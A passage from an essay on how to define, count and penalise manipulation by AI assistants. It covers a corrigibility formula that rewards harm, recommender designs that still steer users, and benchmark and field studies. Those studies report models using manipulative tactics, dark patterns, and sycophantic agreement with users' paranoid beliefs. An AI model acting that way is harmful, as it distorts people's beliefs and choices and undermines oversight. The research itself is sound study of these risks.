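| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Manipulation, if the assistant would have used anything that sold tickets | It disregarded whether the crashes were a good reason |
| The four ingredients of Carroll and colleagues | No overall verdict | Incentive present, intent untested, covertness likely, harm small |
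| Article 5(1)(a) | Probably not banned | $40 and five hours are not significant harm |

Small changes to the story would change these results even if the message's wording stayed the same. If the man had been travelling to receive a donated kidney and lost it by arriving five hours late, the harm would be significant and the ban might apply. If he had asked whether any planes had crashed lately, the reply would have been an honest answer. A banner disclosing that the site earns more from rail tickets would make the influence much less hidden, but his fear would be just as exaggerated.

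### Labels for an influence count

Anne Barnhill argues that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that people complain about and asking whether it is a problem. An influence count could follow her advice by labeling each action with any such features.

One label would record whether the message misled. The auditor can test a true message for this by adding what it left out. Suppose another group of travellers reads the same sentence about crashes, followed by the number of safe flights, and their chance of taking the train is 0.34. Then 0.36 of the original shift of 0.4 depended on the omission. Another label would record whether the person knew what the assistant was trying to get her to do, and on whose behalf. The auditor would also need to record pressure, such as a threat, a request repeated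 after a refusal, or an appeal to a weakness the person had disclosed.

Klenk's account requires a label for how the assistant chose its words. An auditor could test this by offering the assistant two equally effective messages, only one of which gives the customer a relevant reason. An assistant that uses both equally often is probably choosing messages only for their effect.

Harm needs a label separate from manipulation, because manipulation can have good results. If Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, Irving might stop her by playing on her guilt. That could be the right thing to do, all things considered, but it would still have been better to find a way that didn't manipulate her.

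The number of acts that count as manipulation depends on the definition. Suppose an assistant influences people 100 times and conceals its purpose each time. Twenty of these acts mislead, 15 put pressure on a known weakness, and 5 of these do both. Rudinow's definition requires deception or playing on a weakness, so 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 acts count. Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation combines elements of deception and coercion, so only the 5 that do both would count. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, so all 100 count if concealing the purpose is enough to make an influence hidden.

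An auditor who publishes a single total therefore has to state which definition it uses, and should ideally publish the labels too. Some labels require more access to assign than others. Anyone who knows the facts can find repeated requests and false statements in a transcript, but finding a concealed purpose may require seeing the company's instructions, and testing how the assistant chooses its words requires experiments on the system itself.

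## Can a formula penalise manipulation but allow advice?

An auditor can label manipulative acts after they happen, but a developer who wants to train an assistant not to manipulate people needs a quantity that a computer can calculate and an optimiser can reduce. Reducing it mustn't stop the assistant from giving advice, which also changes people's minds, sometimes more thoroughly than manipulation does.

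In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made one of the most explicit attempts at this. He wanted a formula for corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system helps people to correct it, change it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) apply the underlying proposal to the large general-purpose models behind chat assistants. They propose that such a model should aim above all to empower designated people, its "principals", to guide, correct and control it.

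Harms says a corrigible system lets its principal fix the system's flaws *freely*. On his definition, a person does something freely if nothing outside her constrains her, manipulates her values, or controls her thinking so as to hide certain outcomes from her. This definition combines freedom to act with acting freely, which Carter keeps apart. Harms also uses "manipulation" broadly enough to count handcuffing someone, or even standing in her way, as a mild form of it.

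### Power times similarity

Harms measures a person's power by how far the outcome depends on her values through what she does:

power = average of v(outcome if she acts on v) − average of v(outcome if she acts on v′)

Here v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn separately from a fixed list of values a person might have, and v(outcome) is how good an outcome is according to v. In both terms, her real values are v′ and everything around her responds to those values, so only her action differs. The formula therefore compares how good the outcome is according to v when she acts on v with how good it is when she doesn't.

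Suppose a subscriber is better off cancelling her plan if she cares more about evenings with friends, and keeping it if she cares more about evenings at home. The list gives each possibility a probability of ½. The suitable outcome is worth 1 and the other 0. If she uses the company's confusing website, she gets what she asks for 70% of the time, so the first term is 0.7. The second term is 0.5, because an action based on randomly drawn values suits v half the time. Her power is the difference, 0.2. With an assistant that carries out 90% of requests correctly, her power rises to 0.4.

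An assistant that ignored a user's requests and acted on her facial expressions would give her a power of 0, even if it always guessed correctly what she wanted. Harms intended this result. He imagines a queen whose servants read her body language and bring her favourite food whatever she orders. He considers her powerless because her orders make no difference.

In this formula, empowerment is her power given what the AI does minus her power if the AI did nothing. For the assistant that carries out 90% of requests, empowerment is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used the same name for a different quantity, a channel capacity.)

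Power can't detect persuasion, because v and v′ come from a fixed list and not from the values she is actually likely to have. Harms fixed the list deliberately. If he had used her actual probabilities, a system could have raised her power by making her values more random. He adds a separate factor for persuasion:

score = empowerment × similarity

Similarity compares the probabilities of her having various values, given what the AI does, with the same probabilities if it had done nothing. It is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge. Harms mentions one version, which is e to the power of minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the probability that she cares more about her friends falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 1.76 and the similarity is 0.17.

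| What the assistant does | Empowerment | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carries out 90% of her requests | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Does so, and turns her against her friends | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Does so, and discusses philosophy with her, which changes her values as much | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Carries out only 60% of her requests | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Carries out only 60%, and turns her against her friends | −0.1 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

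Harms concedes that the penalty discourages the assistant from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection. His example is talking about the history of philosophy, as in the philosophy row. He calls the penalty a bad choice but says he doesn't know a better one.

The score also puts the last two rows in the wrong order. An assistant that obstructs *and* manipulates her outranks one that only obstructs her, because multiplying a negative number by a small similarity brings it closer to zero. An optimiser would choose neither, since doing nothing scores 0, but the error would mislead an auditor who used the score to rank assistants. Harms's separate measure of manipulation doesn't have this fault. It adds any loss of power to 1, divides the sum by similarity and subtracts 1, which gives 0.1 for obstruction alone and about 5.4 for both. But it still gives the philosopher and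 the assistant that disparaged her friends the same figure, 4.8.

### Values and plans

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the penalty is even worse than Harms admits. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he objects that plainly true information can change what a person wants, so an assistant that mustn't change what people want could hardly tell them anything.

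Harms replied in the comments that the penalty covers only what people ultimately care about, not their plans for getting it. The system may tell him that a shop is closed, even though he will then drop his plan to go there. But it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He illustrated the distinction with a drive home when an accident had closed the road through a small town. He took a detour, but his way of judging outcomes stayed the same.

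This distinction lets the formula allow much ordinary advice. A subscriber who learns that the service will soon add films she has been waiting for may decide to stay, but her values don't change, so her similarity stays at 1. The assistant that turned her against her friends did change her values. The formula therefore separates two cases that counts of influence and measures of options treat alike. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection.

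The penalty still applies to the philosophy conversation, and Harms doesn't deny that it should under his stopgap. He said he worries about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of facts. The pig stories could all be true, and many people would be glad to have heard them. The system also needs a working model of human values to predict which sentences would disturb them, whereas corrigibility was attractive partly because designers wouldn't have to specify human values in advance.

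### What would have happened otherwise

A penalty based on how far her values move from what they would have been if the AI did nothing also discourages the AI from protecting her against other people's manipulation. Suppose a cult is recruiting the subscriber, and without help she would join and adopt its values. An assistant that warned her off would be penalised for moving her values away from that baseline. Harms agreed with a reader who raised this problem, and added that in the extreme case the system might manipulate her on the cult's behalf, to bring her values back to the baseline.

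The baseline becomes stranger over long periods. If an AI did nothing for a year, its owners would presumably replace it with one that worked. If the replacement would have changed the owners' values, the original AI scores better by changing them in the same way.

Harms suggested comparing only the present moment. Suppose a random device very rarely freezes the system for one minute. The formula would compare the person's values now with the values she would have during such a minute. These would be nearly the same, so the system could warn her about the cult whenever she asked. But slow persuasion might also go unpenalised. If each day's messages produce a hundredth of the total change in her values, her values in any single minute won't differ much from the baseline.

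Another reader proposed comparing an action with the ordinary ways of carrying out the same instruction. A system told "Teach me about philosophy" would be allowed about as much influence as philosophy lessons usually have. This would allow the conversation that Harms's penalty discourages. Harms thought it might work but worried that a system could use the permitted influence to promote the views of somebody who had offered it resources in return.

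### The minus sign

Harms withdrew the formula the following year because a system that maximised it could have an incentive to do as much harm as possible. This problem is unrelated to philosophy lessons.

Subtracting the second term causes the problem. Suppose the subscriber always asks for what suits the values she is acting on, and the assistant can see both her request and her real values. The assistant can also cause a disaster worth −10 to her whatever she values. Compare an obedient assistant with one that carries out requests that don't fit her real values and causes the disaster whenever a request does fit them.

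| Assistant | Difference between the terms if v = v′ | Difference if v ≠ v′ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Causes the disaster when her request fits her values | −10 − (−10) = 0 | 1 − (−10) = 11 | 5.5 |

The disaster makes the subtracted term very low, so the difference is large. This assistant would score eleven times as high as the obedient one, even though it would almost never let real people use the power being measured. They usually ask for what suits them, and that is when it would cause the disaster.

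Dropping the second term fixes this case, since the obedient assistant then scores 1 and the other −4.5. But Harms expects that when a request is unclear, the system would then score higher by serving whatever values are most common on the list. If most possible values would be easier to serve with more resources, the system might gather resources until somebody clarified the request. He also tried adding another layer of hypothetical values, but this kept a minus sign and made the formula harder to understand. In the end he recommended keeping it only as a warning.

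Harms still regards corrigibility as a promising target, and he said from the start that nobody should train a powerful system on his formula. He trusted people's ability to spot bad behaviour in concrete examples more than any equation. When Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025, he said that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea.

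### Petrov's breakfast

Another approach leaves people's values out of the objective, so that the system has no reason to change them. Stuart Armstrong, who developed the idea with Rebecca Gorman, explains it with an event from the Cold War. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that five nuclear missiles were heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, disobeyed orders by not passing the warning on, which may have prevented a nuclear war.

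Armstrong's *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* varies the story. In one version, we know that Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. This knowledge doesn't seem to affect his freedom, since it doesn't change what he did. In another version, somebody chose the porridge in order to bring about his decision, which Armstrong calls manipulation. In a third, a gunman forces Petrov to keep quiet, which is coercion.

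An AI butler has to serve Petrov something, and letting him go hungry would have effects too. If the butler knows what each breakfast leads to, it can't avoid influencing Petrov's decision, and Armstrong thinks keeping the butler ignorant would be foolish. He proposes indifference instead. The butler may know how breakfast affects the decision but must ignore that effect when choosing what to serve.

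Suppose Petrov would pass on the report with probability 0.1 after porridge and 0.8 after eggs. With eggs as the baseline, serving porridge has a distance of 0.7 and counts as an influence action whatever the butler's reason. Under Armstrong's condition, serving porridge is acceptable if the butler does it because Petrov likes porridge. An auditor can't determine the butler's reason from a log of breakfasts, but could test for it in simulation by swapping the two probabilities. If the butler then switches to eggs, its reasons for serving porridge included the effect on Petrov's decision.

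Indifference handles the philosophy conversation well. A system that is indifferent to what the subscriber ends up believing can answer her questions, and a formula would not penalise it even if she changed her mind completely.

It is less convincing when much depends on the decision. One commenter said that a well-designed AI *should* choose the breakfast that prevents a nuclear war, and Armstrong agreed that saving the world was a clearly positive case. Another pointed out that knowledge does affect responsibility, as when an adult hands a child a deadly weapon that looks like a water pistol. A butler that knows eggs will start a war, and serves them because Petrov enjoys them, hasn't manipulated him, but most people would still hold it or its makers partly responsible.

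A third commenter suggested that the butler tell Petrov what it knows about eggs and let him decide what to eat. This seems the best answer when there is time to explain and the person can follow. The commenter conceded that a large gap in intelligence would limit how much a system could explain.

### Cats, pandas and a flaming mace

To train a system to be indifferent, a developer has to remove one route by which its actions earn reward. *Counterfactual control incentives*, by Armstrong and Gorman, discusses a design by Ryan Carey and colleagues for a recommender that earns reward when users click. A post can lead to clicks directly, because it interests a user, or indirectly, by changing her opinions so that she clicks more later. Under this design, the system chooses posts by predicting what she would click if her opinions stayed the same. Researchers call such objectives path-specific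 because they count only some of the causal paths from action to reward.

A commenter gave an example with a sequence of five posts. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5 and leaves if she doesn't click. She clicks on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but if she does, the post changes her opinion of pandas and she clicks on every panda post after that.

| Sequence | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if her opinions never changed |
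|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary recommender shows pandas because turning her into a panda enthusiast doubles the clicks. The path-specific recommender uses the last column in its calculation, so it shows cats.

The recommender has no incentive to change a user's opinions, but it can still change them by accident. If every available post changes people's opinions, the user's opinions will change whichever posts it picks. The recommender also needs a good estimate of the user's original opinions, which is hard to get from click records that it has already affected. One remedy is to learn only from users who have seen a single post, but that throws away most of the data.

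Armstrong and Gorman found a worse problem, which they illustrate with a mobile game. The game can match a new player against a stronger one who wields an expensive weapon, so that the loser wants to buy it. Suppose a cheap longsword and a costly flaming mace are equally good, and the new player knows it. If he loses to a mace, he overrates maces afterwards, but he has also picked up some idea of how to fight with one. The designers want the system to ignore the overrating, so they have it predict purchases as though he still thought the weapons equally good.

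But no player in the data has learned to use a mace while still rating the weapons equally, so the system can explain past purchases perfectly by either players' rankings of the weapons or their skills. The correction works if the system uses rankings, but if it uses skills, it predicts that a player who has learned about maces will buy one, and it keeps matching beginners against mace-wielders as it did before the correction. When the expensive weapon was another sword, so that players learned the same skills either way, the correction worked as intended.

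The researchers who proposed this design agreed that removing an incentive doesn't make a person's opinions safe from influence. Armstrong answered that the danger went beyond side effects, since the system can learn to act just as if it were deliberately manipulating the player. Another commenter tried treating skills the same way as rankings, and then did the same for every other link the system might exploit. Each step made the system less able to sell anything, and he remarked that choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

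The streaming company would face the same difficulty if it rewarded its assistant for customers' ratings of the chat instead of for keeping subscribers. Suppose people who stay give an average of 4.5 stars and people who leave give 3.5. The assistant may still learn to make people stay, because staying predicts a high rating.

### Penalising the change itself

Indifference ignores accidental changes, whereas a penalty on the size of the change covers them too. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried this in their 2022 recommender study. In general form, the system maximises

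engagement − λ × shift from the baseline

where λ sets how much engagement it will give up to avoid a given shift. Training with the penalty reduced the shifts in users' preferences. Because the users were simulated, this is evidence that such training can work, not that it protects real people.

A penalty like this has the same drawback as Harms's. If a recommender introduces a woman to opera and she comes to love it, the penalty counts against the system because her preferences now differ from her initial ones. She might well have chosen to love opera given full control over how her tastes changed, but nobody can observe what she would have chosen.

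The problem was still open in 2024, when Carroll, Foote and colleagues found that ruling out all influence usually left a system unable to improve on doing nothing.

Byrnes considers using as a baseline what the person would conclude if she had unlimited time and good conditions to reflect. This would at least permit advice, because a system would manipulate her only if it moved her away from that conclusion, and moving her towards it would count as counsel. The philosophy lessons would usually pass. But he isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result, or that everybody's reflection would lead to true beliefs, and a person with infinite time might go mad. A system that could already predict her final conclusion might also ignore her present objections.

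A commenter on his post described a different way to use hypothetical people, based on a proposal by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. The system considers all the actions it could take and the future person each would produce, and it takes an action only if those people, considered together, approve of it. Suppose an assistant could have ten different conversations with the subscriber, and only one would turn her against her friends. The person produced by that conversation would be pleased with it, as the contented user was, but the other nine would be appalled, so the assistant may not have that conversation. It may teach her philosophy if most of the ten would welcome the lesson.

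This proposal separates the two cases better than any of the penalties, but it depends on how the system weighs the possible futures. If the system listed the same hostile conversation a hundred times with slightly different wording, the people that conversation produced would outvote the others. The commenter, who had low confidence in his account of the proposal, acknowledged difficulties of this kind. He also suspected that the proposal would fail with very intelligent systems if the judges were always human.

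### Does manipulation have a precise definition?

Byrnes suspects that no such formula exists, at least none that would help with the systems he works on. He argues that in everyday thinking, a choice is a person's own if it began with her free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace her action to Bob's wishes and say that he manipulated her. This works only because we picture the will as something that causes choices and has no causes itself. But her deepest wishes also have causes, such as her biology, her upbringing and the conversation she had last week. The idea that her choices begin with her would be of little use to a system that could predict her reaction to every sentence.

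Our choice of word also depends on whether we approve of the influence. People who learn to change others' minds mostly call what they do inspiration or leadership, and Byrnes fears that an AI trained to avoid "manipulation" would label its own behaviour just as favourably. It could slowly shift what people consider acceptable while classifying this as helpful advice.

The argument about free will doesn't show that a precise definition of manipulation is impossible. One commenter defined a common kind of manipulation without mentioning free will: A tells H falsehoods or partial truths, H predictably forms mistaken beliefs, and H then acts on them in a way that serves A. The invented account review and the travel assistant's selective report about plane crashes both fit this definition. Byrnes replied that he discussed free will to make readers open to the possibility that no definition exists,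 and that his case depends on his survey of the definitions people have proposed. That seems right. The commenter's definition is hard to apply when A changes what H wants, because the result can then be judged by what H wanted before or by what H wants now.

Byrnes's objection to indifference is stronger. He wants future AI systems to discover important, unfamiliar truths and explain them to people. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused, tries another example and plans the next lesson around the misunderstanding, all to bring the pupil to a particular belief. A system indifferent to what its pupil ended up believing would be a poor teacher. But because beliefs and desires are entangled, a system that aims at particular beliefs also steers, to some extent, what the pupil wants.

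The most promising reply came from a commenter who suggested that the system should aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, but not for them to reach any particular verdict. A tutor explaining the case against eating meat would earn credit if the pupil could accurately state the argument and the best objection to it, and no extra credit if she stopped eating meat. This allows everything Byrnes asks of a teacher except wanting the pupil to agree. It requires a test of understanding that doesn't favour one conclusion, which is easier to write for the ethics of meat than for the two medicines that are fatal together, because someone who understood that evidence would be unlikely to take both. The tutor also has to choose which arguments to teach, and could steer its pupil through that choice even if it explained each argument perfectly.

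Byrnes's survey also covers Jacob Cannell, whose 2022 essay proposed human empowerment as very nearly a sufficient goal for AI. Byrnes read him as hoping that an AI would learn from its own case what it means not to be manipulated, then apply the idea to people. Cannell replied that this wasn't quite his view. He does expect powerful systems to learn to seek power over their surroundings, but said that this alone would produce something dangerous and sociopathic. He agreed that people's changeable desires complicate any plan for aligning AI with human interests, and that a system devoted to empowering people might find that manipulating them was the best way to do it. He said parents face a similar trade-off with their children. This concedes Byrnes's main point about empowerment, because we can't use empowerment to define manipulation if manipulating people is sometimes the best way to empower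 them.

### Definitions for different jobs

Much of the disagreement depends on how hard a system will optimise against the definition. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader suggested that if a man asks an AI to help him choose shoes and would end up with blue ones whatever he liked beforehand, the AI has probably manipulated him. Others replied that the shop might stock only blue shoes, and that an AI could manipulate someone's ability to notice manipulation. The first reader answered that this was his current best way of thinking about manipulation, not a definition that would withstand unlimited optimisation.

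An auditor could use the test on today's assistants by giving simulated customers different starting values and checking whether their final choices still differ. The assistant that turns everyone against their friends would fail, and philosophy lessons that lead different people to different conclusions would pass. An effective warning about the two medicines would also fail, because nearly everyone who hears it does the same thing. The auditor would have to read the messages to see that the customers chose alike because they had learned a fact.

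A developer who trains a system on the definition needs something more robust. Harms's similarity factor might work for narrow tasks such as rebooking flights, where no conversation should change what a customer cares about, as long as the system can distinguish values from plans. Indifference suits assistants whose developers can specify which decision the system should not try to influence, and can find training data in which that decision isn't correlated with something they reward. A streaming company that used it would also have to stop using the save rate as a goal. Tutoring systems need the version that rewards understanding.

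None of these would satisfy Byrnes, whose concern is systems that understand people far better than people understand themselves and that also have goals of their own in the world. The obvious fallback is to let people judge which interactions are acceptable and have the system learn from their judgments. One commenter thought this would be good enough for a system that follows instructions, because the user could tell it to report anything she might consider manipulative and then forbid it. Another replied that a system with its own goals could keep her from ever asking for that report. Byrnes worries that, over the years, the system's influence could change the standards by which people judge it.

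## What have measurements of AI systems found?

Each of the main studies of AI systems measures something close to the influence count, but none computes the count itself. Some researchers score what an assistant writes. Others measure how much people's beliefs and choices change after a conversation, or search real conversations for signs that users have let the assistant judge for them. The results often differ, which matters to anyone who plans to count influence actions.

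### Marking what an assistant writes

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 models on how well they support human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape their future through their actions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of simulated user messages, which the researchers filtered down to 500 for each of six kinds of situation. Another OpenAI model, o3, then scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

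| Dimension | What the user's message contains | What earns points | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | A request that lacks crucial information | Asking for it | 12.8% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | An odd value, such as a preference for palindromic numbers, that conflicts with something like money | Helping the user act on the odd value | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | A paragraph with one false claim in it | Correcting the claim unasked | 30.7% |
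| Defer Important Decisions | A plea to make a major life decision for the user | Leaving the decision to her | 38.7% |
| Encourage Learning | A student's question, with a request not to give the answer away | Guiding her towards the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | A proposal that the model become, say, her boyfriend or financial adviser | Declining and explaining its limits | 37.2% |

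Anthropic's Claude models did best overall. They had the highest average for leaving important decisions to the user, at 60.7% against 21.2% for OpenAI's models. But they came last at avoiding value manipulation, with 23.3% against 56.2% for Meta's models, which suggests they were the most likely to argue with a user's reasons for a decision.

Suppose a woman wants to take a job because its salary is a palindromic number, although another job pays $5,000 more. An assistant that urged her to take the better-paid job would lose points, but it is debatable whether arguing with her is manipulation. If the assistant did so by openly telling her what she would give up, most philosophical definitions would class this as advice.

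The benchmark rewards some kinds of influence, such as correcting a user's false belief. A measure that only counts influence can reward an assistant for staying silent, but silence would presumably score badly on this benchmark because half of its dimensions require questions, corrections or teaching.

A developer's average can hide large differences between its models. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% for deferring important decisions, while GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. Small changes to a prompt could also lower a model's score. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for asking clarifying questions, while twelve of the 20 models scored under 10%. But its score fell with almost any addition to the user's message, such as a word limit. Companies routinely add their own instructions to the models they deploy, so their assistants could behave quite differently from the models that Sturgeon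 and colleagues tested.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models for dark patterns, a term from software design for features that steer people against their own intentions. The study put 660 prompts to 14 models and used three of those models to judge the replies. Dark patterns appeared in 48% of the conversations. The most common was "sneaking", in which a model changes the meaning of a text that the user asked it to summarise or rephrase (79%), followed by attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user (77%). The rarest was sycophancy, or distorting the truth to suit the user's views (13%). Model averages ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

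Every prompt was written to provoke a dark pattern, so these figures don't show that people meet dark patterns in half of their ordinary conversations. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

The ranking depends on what counts as a dark pattern. One of the six categories covers a model's willingness to write harmful material, such as misinformation or advice on committing crimes. Writing such material may be dangerous, but it isn't a way of influencing the user who asked for it. Across all six categories, GPT-4o's dark-pattern rate is 55% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's is 53%. Without the harmful material category, GPT-4o's rate falls to 50% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's rises to 57%.

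Claude models scored best overall in both benchmarks. But nobody in either benchmark had a belief to change or a decision to make, so we can't tell from the scores whether these behaviours affect people.

### Does more manipulation change more minds?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind counted manipulative tactics and measured people's decisions in the same experiment, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds or a choice between two invented food supplements, and gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100.

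About a third of the participants then read flip cards that leaned towards one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. One version of the instructions required particular manipulative tactics. The other gave only the goal and a ban on inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. A language model checked Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency.

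| Public policy conversations | Flip cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a manipulative tactic | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Opponents who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| People willing to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| People willing to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Gemini used a manipulative tactic in more than three times as many replies when it was instructed to manipulate as when it was not. But the differences in the effects on beliefs and behaviour, shown in the last two columns, are small enough that they could be due to chance.

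An auditor who counted manipulative replies would therefore rate one version more than three times as bad as the other, even though the share of opponents who changed sides was 18 percentage points higher than with the flip cards for one version and 14 points higher for the other. Counting tactics is much cheaper than running an experiment, but here it would have been a poor substitute for measuring influence.

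The other topics complicate this result. In finance and health, the instructions to manipulate made a significant difference in three of eight comparisons. For supplements, 55% of people switched to the model's recommended option when it had those instructions, compared with 41% when it had only the goal and 46% with flip cards. More manipulation may have worked better there, but we can't tell because the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations.

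Success also varied by tactic. People were less likely to come to agree with the model when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of pairs they tested. The model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it was.

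A count of manipulative tactics is still useful because it can record failed attempts, which change nothing and so would be missed by an influence count. The researchers distinguish harm in the process, which subverts a person's reasoning whether or not the manipulation succeeds, from harm in the outcome. For example, a salesman who lies to a customer has treated her badly even if she doesn't believe him.

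The study's measure of success is crude in places. It counts participants as having changed sides if their rating crosses 50, so it includes a move from 49 to 51 but not one from 10 to 49. It also counts people whom the model persuaded with good arguments. The stakes were small, typically a bonus of a few dollars. People in India responded differently from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tested its assistant only on Americans could be quite wrong about its effect elsewhere.

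### Arguing with champions

A model's ability to produce a lot of information quickly might explain most of its influence if manipulative tactics don't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, each participant rated her agreement with one of ten positions on British policy before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

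The human persuaders included random online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after using a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. In every group except the random workers, the best persuader could win £1,000.

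| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems in the first experiment moved people 12.9 points more than an unrelated chat did, but only 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. As in the call centre example, the measured influence depends on the baseline.

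Hackenburg and colleagues then investigated why the AI systems were more persuasive. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies that averaged 54 words, while the AI systems replied almost at once with 294 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that the amount and speed of writing matter, though it doesn't separate their effects. The coached debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation than before coaching, an increase of 54%, without becoming significantly more persuasive.

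The experiment also shows how a count of influence actions could miss a difference that the sum of their effects would capture. Unlimited AI changed people's views by about 4 points more in total than limited AI, in conversations of almost the same length (6.5 and 6.4 turns). If each spread its effect evenly over the turns, unlimited AI would have moved people by about 2.1 points a turn and limited AI by about 1.5. With a threshold of 1 point, both would then have a count of between six and seven.

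This kind of influence is also hard to classify. The AI systems supplied facts, as rational persuasion does, but they had been told to argue for one side, so even their true claims could mislead, as the travel assistant's remark about plane crashes did. The shift in agreement doesn't show whether people ended up better informed. AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). This could be because they had more to learn or, more worryingly, because they were less able to spot what the assistant had left out.

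In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. But text is a favourable setting for AI. Debaters and canvassers usually speak to people, and a listener can't take in 294 words in an instant.

### A week of conversations with Claude

When researchers instruct an AI system to persuade, they learn what it can do, but not what usually happens when people ask it for help. *Who's in Charge?*, led by a researcher at Anthropic, examined ordinary use. Language models classified 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, and the researchers worked from summaries that hid the users' identities.

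*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes three ways a conversation could disempower someone. Reality distortion gives her false beliefs. Value judgement distortion leads her to adopt moral judgements that aren't authentically hers. Action distortion leads her to act in ways that don't fit her values, for example by sending a personal message that the assistant wrote. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards, the researchers mainly rated the potential for each distortion, from none to severe. They also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user saying she regretted sending the message.

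| Type of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The right-hand column includes conversations with only moderate potential, so it isn't a subset of the middle one. The highest figure, 0.076%, comes to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases.

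An average over all conversations is misleading here, as it was for lonely customers. Software development made up about 40% of use and rarely raised any concern. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with about 5% of those about health and about 5% of those about society and culture. Roughly one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and distortion was more common among vulnerable users.

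In most of the reality cases, Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed and seldom invented falsehoods. Some users thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude emphatically agreed. In the action cases, people typically asked what to say to a partner or relative and sent Claude's wording unchanged. Some came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me".

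In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs, often including regret, of distorted actions or value judgements. These results are evidence from real use that user satisfaction is a poor measure of freedom.

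Training a model on such ratings might therefore make it worse. The researchers tested this indirectly with a preference model, a program used in training to predict which replies people would prefer. They generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as randomly selected ones would be, so the preference model neither discouraged such replies nor strongly encouraged them.

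Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't be the whole explanation. New Claude models came out around that time, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they caused the increase. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

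### What would the user have believed anyway?

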